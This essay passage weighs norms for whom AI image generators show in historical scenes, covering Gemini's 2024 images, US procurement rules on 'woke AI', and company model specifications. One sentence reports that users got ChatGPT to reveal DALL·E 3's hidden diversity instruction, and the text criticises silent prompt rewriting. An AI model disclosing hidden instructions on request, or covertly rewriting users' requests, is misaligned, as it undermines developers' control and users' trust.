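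A disclaimer doesn't always undo the effect of a picture either. Robert Nash showed people a doctored photograph of protesters at the 2012 Olympic torch relay. The photograph had small effects on some of their beliefs about the event, and the effects were similar when a caption said it was fake.

Documentary makers have rules closer to the specific notes that helped Butler's students. The Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find historical material for films, published guidelines on generative AI in 2024. The group recommends using original sources where possible and telling the audience when material is generated, through on-screen text or a distinct visual style. It also recommends that film-makers keep an internal list of every generated item and how they made it, so that later researchers don't mistake it for archive footage.

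Ava DuVernay's *14th* (2026) shows how hard it is to decide what needs a notice. The documentary is about the constitutional amendment that made citizenship a birthright in the United States, and her team used AI to animate photographs of Black Americans from the decades after slavery. According to Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026), a reviewer wrote that the subjects "blink, laugh, and fidget". DuVernay replied that "we didn't use it to fabricate a person" and that the animation brought audiences closer to the period. The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest* (2026) compared the look of such films to a sloppy Facebook feed.

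DuVernay is right that these people existed, which makes her film very different from the post about Hannelore Kaufmann, but no camera recorded them laughing. A laugh also suggests a mood, and someone who sat for a portrait a few years after slavery may have had good reasons to look serious. On the scale used for the Trojan weaver, the face would score 10 if the photograph survives unchanged and the laugh would score 1, although a viewer sees both at once.

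The alliance's guidelines do not cover "retouching, restoration, or upres-ing" (increasing a picture's resolution), but even these can add information. *Should we use AI image generators to visualize the past?* warns that enhancing a picture of an archaeological site can obscure the small details that archaeologists use as evidence. In August 1944, Jewish prisoners at Auschwitz secretly took four photographs near a gas chamber. One shows a group of women, small and blurred, before their murder. Someone later retouched it to give them clearer faces and bodies, although the blur was evidence of the danger the photographer faced.

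## Which norm should govern

Even when a picture is labeled as AI-generated, someone has to decide whom it shows. Governments and companies have written a few rules relevant to that decision.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, partly in response to Gemini. One of the order's examples is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope in pictures.

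The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, but it doesn't restrict what companies offer the public. Under "truth-seeking", a model must give truthful answers when a user wants facts or analysis, "prioritize historical accuracy" along with science and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty when reliable information is missing or sources conflict. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

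The order's definition of a language model covers only systems that generate text, so it excludes image generators, even though the order's own example came from one. The definition probably includes the language model that rewrites a prompt, so the order may cover a hidden diversity instruction but not the resulting picture. Even then, "draw me a Viking" is not clearly a request for facts or analysis.

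The example also mixes different kinds of error, because the Founding Fathers were known individuals, while the Vikings were a large population that included a few unusual people. Elsewhere the order condemns the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which could apply to leaving out John Blanke, the Black trumpeter at the Tudor court, as well as to inventing a Black medieval king. But the order doesn't define historical accuracy, so vendors can't tell from it whether an accurate picture has to show what was typical.

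The guidance that followed, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), doesn't define it either and deals mostly with paperwork. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles, and the vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, help for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The guidance mentions instructions on what to do when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Such a request could have revealed the instruction that made DALL·E 3 vary people's descent. However, agencies need only apply the guidance to image generators "where practicable".

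Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. Without a definition of historical accuracy, a vendor could also choose a test that its system passes by never showing the kinds of people who were rare in the setting depicted.

The wording has since begun to vary between agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, a revised draft still required models to "prioritize historical accuracy". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies then criticised the draft. In the final version, the wording is just "prioritize accuracy", and contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to achieve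 it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, though the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that a formal rulemaking will follow. Dropping the word "historical" may change little, since accuracy includes accuracy about the past and the order still binds the agencies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that compliance with the order and the guidance was mandatory, and gave them model contract language. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

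### What the companies have written

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that its models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't address. Depicting the past seems to be such a situation, because OpenAI announced no rule with the revision about whom to show in historical pictures.

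Some of the general rules help anyway. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's comparison of the new text with the old one, explains that when a request is ambiguous, a model should cover all the plausible readings if it can, and ask if it needs to. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Silently rewriting a prompt to add diversity does that, but so does silently choosing the typical face, since any default puts the developer's judgement where the user expressed none.

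Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A history example could easily fail in the same way. Everyone agrees about George Washington, so an example about him would not help a model that has to draw a Tudor musician.

The *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, committed OpenAI to further transparency when it changes a model's behaviour significantly, for instance through system messages. That commitment bears on hidden instructions such as DALL·E 3's diversity instruction, which users had learned about by getting ChatGPT to reveal it.

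Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, which describes the character and values it hopes its chatbot Claude will have. Under its strict honesty standards, Claude should express as much confidence as the evidence supports and should not deliberately create a false impression through selective framing, even if every statement is true. These standards cover sincere assertions but not what Anthropic calls performative ones, such as playing a character or arguing a side on request. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* counts performative assertions among the few acceptable kinds of untruth.

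A novelist's depiction of the Tudor court is therefore performative, while a school worksheet about the court is an assertion. The constitution doesn't say which of these a scene with no stated purpose is, or when a true but rare example becomes selective framing. A scene with nine white trumpeters and a single portrait of Blanke could each give a false impression of the court in 1509.

Google apologised for Gemini's pictures in 2024, but it doesn't seem to have published a rule about who should appear in a historical scene. In 2025, its policy guidelines for the Gemini app prohibited factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. A false picture of a medieval king would rarely cause such harm. Google also wanted Gemini to follow users' directions within certain limits, but that doesn't settle who to show when the user hasn't given any.

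### Show the typical

Someone has to fill these gaps with a norm, meaning a rule for the details that a request leaves open. The simplest is to show whatever was true of most people in the group. The argument for it goes like this:

1. A person who gives only a place, a date and a role usually wants to know what was normal.
2. Viewers treat a lone figure as a fair example of the group.
3. The most common kind of person is the fairest example.
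4. A system should therefore show the most common kind of person.

Arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose an artist draws one of the nine royal trumpeters of 1509, eight of whom were white and one Black, and a judge then picks one of the nine at random. An artist who always draws a white man matches the race of the judge's pick eight times in nine, or 89 percent. An artist who draws a Black man one time in nine matches it with a probability of (8/9)² + (1/9)², or 80 percent. For a single picture, no strategy is more likely to match than drawing the most common option.

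If people request the picture a million times, they get a million white trumpeters. Each picture is defensible, but together they falsely imply that the court had no Black trumpeters. Defenders of the norm can reply that anyone may ask for the exceptions, but that only helps users who know there were some. Someone who has never heard of Blanke would need the chatbot to mention him, so the norm needs at least a sentence of text to go with the picture.

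The typicality norm is also less conservative than it sounds. Most members of a Neanderthal group were women and children, and most people in Viking Age Scandinavia farmed. A developer who followed the norm would have to correct many familiar images, including some that critics of "woke AI" would probably regard as neutral.

### Show only what is attested

A historian might prefer a norm based on evidence instead of frequency:

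1. A realistic picture leads people to believe that such a person existed.
2. Nobody should lead people to believe this without evidence.
3. A system should therefore show only the kinds of people for whom historians have at least one supported case.

The conclusion has to concern kinds of people, because no picture could meet such a standard for every detail of dress and appearance. The standard still has an obvious weakness, because clerks, captains and judges decided whose lives to record. There is no record of friendship among the captives on the slave ship where the girl called Venus died. If every picture of the hold showed only what was recorded, viewers would conclude that nobody there comforted anyone.

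One reply is that leaving something out of a picture doesn't deny it. This works in some cases, such as the trumpeters. A woman who passed as a man among them would have looked like a man, so a picture of nine apparent men is compatible with her being there. The reply fails for Venus, because a picture of captives who ignore each other suggests something about how they behaved. Supporters could fall back on a weaker rule that permits unrecorded scenes if the picture or its caption marks them as conjecture. That is close to what Saidiya Hartman did in prose, but the rule would no longer require pictures to show only what is recorded.

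Requiring evidence can rule out some candidates, but a system also needs another norm to choose among the rest. For example, a white trumpeter and a Black one both qualify.

### Sample in proportion

Picking at random is the natural candidate:

1. A popular system answers the same request many thousands of times.
2. People form an idea of how common something was from all the pictures they and others see.
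3. That idea will be accurate if each kind of person appears as often in the pictures as in the group.
4. A system should therefore choose at random, using the historical shares.

Supplying the shares is difficult. In 1509 one royal trumpeter in nine was Black, but a request for "a Tudor court musician" also covers lutenists and singers, over a period of 118 years. Nobody knows whether Blanke was the only Black trumpeter, but if he was, and the court always had nine, his service of a little over four years makes up about 0.4 percent of all the years that trumpeters served.

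Supporters can answer that a rough share is better than none. By simple subtraction this is not always true. If the real share is 1 percent, a system that uses 3 percent is off by two points, while one that never shows the minority is off by only one. But the two errors affect people differently when they meet new evidence. Bayes' rule describes how a reasonable person should respond:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | it happened) / P(evidence | it did not happen)

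Someone who has learned from pictures that Black trumpeters were slightly more common than they were will still accept the wage book that records Blanke's pay. Someone who has learned that there were none starts with a probability of zero, which the wage book cannot raise. Few people hold a belief that firmly, but the commentator who mocked the BBC's dark-skinned Roman officer came close.

This approach can also mislead individual users. A pupil who happens to get the Black trumpeter, with no explanation, may think he was typical, while a pupil who gets someone else may think he never existed. The system could add a note whenever chance produces someone rare, but this would help only the first pupil.

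### Make overlooked people visible

Some people think that matching the historical share isn't enough, because viewers have already seen so many misleading pictures:

1. Older pictures left out many people who were really there.
2. Those pictures still shape what viewers believe.
3. New pictures that only match the true share can't quickly correct a belief that is far from it.
4. A system should therefore show overlooked people more often than they occurred.

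Suppose a museum visitor has seen twenty pictures of Henry VIII's trumpeters, all white, and will see twenty more. If Blanke appears in one ninth of the new pictures, he will be in only one eighteenth of all forty. To bring the total up to one ninth, he has to appear in two ninths of the new pictures, twice his real share.

By the same sum, following the norm would mislead a child who has never seen a picture of a Tudor trumpeter. The child has no false belief to correct and will come away with an exaggerated belief. The correction also has to stop at some point, or generated pictures will eventually create the opposite error. A company can rarely know which pictures a user has already seen.

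Somebody also has to decide who counts as overlooked. The diversity instructions of 2022 and 2023 dealt with race and sex, but old people, children, servants and disabled people are missing from pictures of the past too. In the United States a vendor would have to apply this norm carefully, because the executive order condemns the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". An openly stated policy would be easier to defend under the order than a hidden one.

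A more serious objection is that making overlooked people visible can hide injustice. Showing white, Black and Asian soldiers serving Hitler as equals makes a racist army look tolerant. Most supporters of the norm would probably accept this, and would answer that overlooked people should appear in the circumstances in which they lived. Indian soldiers in German uniform, for example, would appear in their own legion. This is a good reply, but it means that following the norm requires historical research as well as a variety of faces.

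### Follow the user's stated purpose

All four norms so far ignore why someone wants the picture. The last one starts from that:

1. Whether a picture is right depends on what it is for.
2. The user knows this better than the company does.
3. A departure from the record harms nobody who knows about it.
4. A system should therefore serve the purpose the user states, even if it means departing from the record.

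In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives a political reason that supports the same conclusion when it rejects AI whose "benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". A company that decides how everyone may imagine the past would have a good deal of that kind of control.

But most people who type "a Viking" state no purpose. The norm works well for the novelist who explains a scene in three paragraphs, but it gives no guidance on short requests, where defaults matter most. A system can guess the purpose from the wording, but then it is following its own guess. The updated Spec addresses this danger by having the model raise considerations the user might care about, without treating what it predicts the user will choose as a decision the user has already made.

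The third premise is also weak, because pictures reach people who don't know that they depart from the historical record, and because some users want to deceive. Someone who orders a fake photograph of a Holocaust victim to earn money on Facebook has stated a purpose or can easily invent a respectable one. The norm therefore needs limits that don't depend on the user's stated purpose.

### Three requests under the five norms

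The table applies each norm to the same three short requests.

| Norm | "A German soldier in 1943" | "A Tudor court musician" | "A pope" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the typical | A white man | A white man | An elderly Italian man |
| Show only what is attested | A white man, or an Indian or Arab in his own unit | A white man, or John Blanke | Any man on the list of popes |
| Sample in proportion | A white man almost always, an Indian about once in 2,600 pictures | A white man mostly, a Black trumpeter one time in nine if the request specifies the trumpeters of 1509 | An Italian about four times in five, one of the three popes described as African about once in 89 |
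| Make overlooked people visible | Often an Indian legionary, with the legion explained | Often Blanke, in his place among the king's trumpeters | Often an early African pope, with his skin colour marked as a guess |
| Follow the stated purpose | No answer unless the user gives a purpose; for a novel about the Indian Legion, an Indian | No answer unless the user gives a purpose; for a lesson on Black Tudors, Blanke | No answer unless the user gives a purpose; for a satire, a woman if the user wants one |

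None of the norms justifies showing a woman as pope, or an Asian woman in German uniform, when the user hasn't asked for it. There is no supported case of either, so even someone who wants overlooked people to be visible has no documented example to depict. Gemini's worst pictures of 2024 were therefore wrong under every norm.

The norms give different results for people who were rare but real, and Blanke is the hardest case. He never appears unprompted under typicality, appears occasionally under proportional sampling, and appears often under visibility. For the German soldier, typicality and proportional sampling give almost the same result, because proportional sampling would produce only about 385 Indians in a million requests.

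How to depict the pope depends largely on the date, which the request omits. A picture of the present pope would show Leo XIV, an American from Chicago. In May 2025 the genealogist Jari Honora found records that describe his mother's parents, who lived in New Orleans, as Black or mulatto. One of the pope's brothers told reporters that the family didn't identify as Black, and most viewers would take Leo for white. So there is documentary evidence of a pope with recent Black ancestry, but an image generator that gave him darker skin to make this visible would portray a known man falsely.

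One ordinary picture also cannot show which norm a system follows. A picture of a white trumpeter is compatible with all five norms. Someone who objects to it has to object to the hundreds of other pictures the system makes, which few users see.

The norms can work together because they apply to different parts of the decision. The user's stated purpose should come first, within limits on deception. If the user states none, the system should leave out people whose presence no evidence supports, or mark them as conjecture. Typicality is a sensible choice for a single figure, since a typical person is more likely, and proportion for crowds and large sets, which have room for somebody rare. The accompanying text can mention overlooked people and offer another picture. Someone who thinks older pictures did great harm will find this too timid, and may reasonably want Blanke in the second picture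 without having to ask for him. Further historical research cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about how much a company should do to correct what people already believe.

### Classrooms, games, news and private art

The right mix of typical and exceptional cases depends partly on where people will see the picture. Pupils tend to trust what they see in class and have few ways to check it, so a worksheet should show the typical case, name its place and date, and mention the exceptions. A teacher whose lesson is about the exceptions can say so when requesting the picture.

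Proportional sampling suits games better than any other setting. A player may pass five hundred townspeople in an evening, so a feature found in 1 percent of people would appear about five times, and the software can give each character clothes and work that fit. The hero can still be anyone who suits the story.

News needs the strictest rule. Readers treat a picture beside a report as evidence, so an editor should use a real photograph, or a drawing that nobody could mistake for one. A generated photo of a soldier would be fabricated evidence even if it guessed his face correctly. But historical accuracy gives a company no reason to interfere with private art, such as a picture of Henry VIII's court full of Black trumpeters for a user's bedroom wall.

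A chatbot often can't see the setting, however. OpenAI's updated Spec has a subsection on how models should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. A user who has asked for worksheets all term probably wants another one. But Mowshowitz notes that a model should avoid generalising too far from this history, and a teacher may want a silly birthday card with Henry VIII on a motorbike. The setting can also change later, as when the bedroom picture turns up in a school presentation. For realistic pictures that depart from the record, a visible note inside the frame is worth the small damage to the composition.

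### One default for millions of people

A model differs from an illustrator, who also chooses whom to show, because its default affects everyone who uses it. Suppose a hundred illustrators, choosing separately, draw the Tudor court, and each has a 5 percent chance of including Blanke. The chance that all of them leave him out is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If all hundred use one model with a fixed default, and its developer had the same 5 percent chance of including him, the chance that he appears in none of the pictures is 95 percent.

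Anthropic's constitution notes that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes compound. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. For a short request about the Tudor court, those people include pupils, novelists and people making a joke, and an ordinary trumpeter and a line about Blanke would serve most of them well.

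The number of people an AI system reaches strengthens the case against a default that never shows people who were rare in their time and place. It equally strengthens the case against a secret correction, because one company's opinion about who has been overlooked would reach just as many people, and they would have no rival textbook to compare it with. If companies published their defaults, historians could criticise them. Companies could also try different defaults, and the executive order leaves some room for that, since it told the budget office to avoid over-prescription.

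### Perpetrators and victims

A wrong face among Tudor musicians misleads people about a court, but one among German soldiers can mislead them about who committed a crime and why. Some men of colour wore German uniform, but a Black soldier who met the German army was much more likely to be its enemy or prisoner. In *Hitler's African Victims* (2006), the historian Raffael Scheck estimated that German troops captured and murdered up to 3,000 Black soldiers of the French army in 1940. If a system adds a Black man to a German squad for variety and never shows those prisoners, it presents a group of victims as perpetrators.

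Leaving out rare perpetrators also does harm. French civilians accused men of the Indian Legion of rape and looting during the retreat of 1944, and a history without the legion leaves out what those civilians suffered. With victims, omission is often the greater danger. The Nazis murdered hundreds of thousands of Roma but far more Jews, so a system that showed victims in proportion to their numbers would seldom show Roma. Yet inventing faces for them would repeat the harm that the German memorial sites protested against.

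When the stakes are high, evidence should therefore take priority over both frequency and variety. A system should use documented units and places, prefer surviving photographs to generated ones, and never invent a named victim. It should not refuse every request about the period, because a student still needs to know what a German soldier looked like. For "a German soldier in 1943", it should show an ordinary white infantryman and add a sentence explaining that the army also recruited Indians and Arabs, kept them in separate units and treated them as inferiors.
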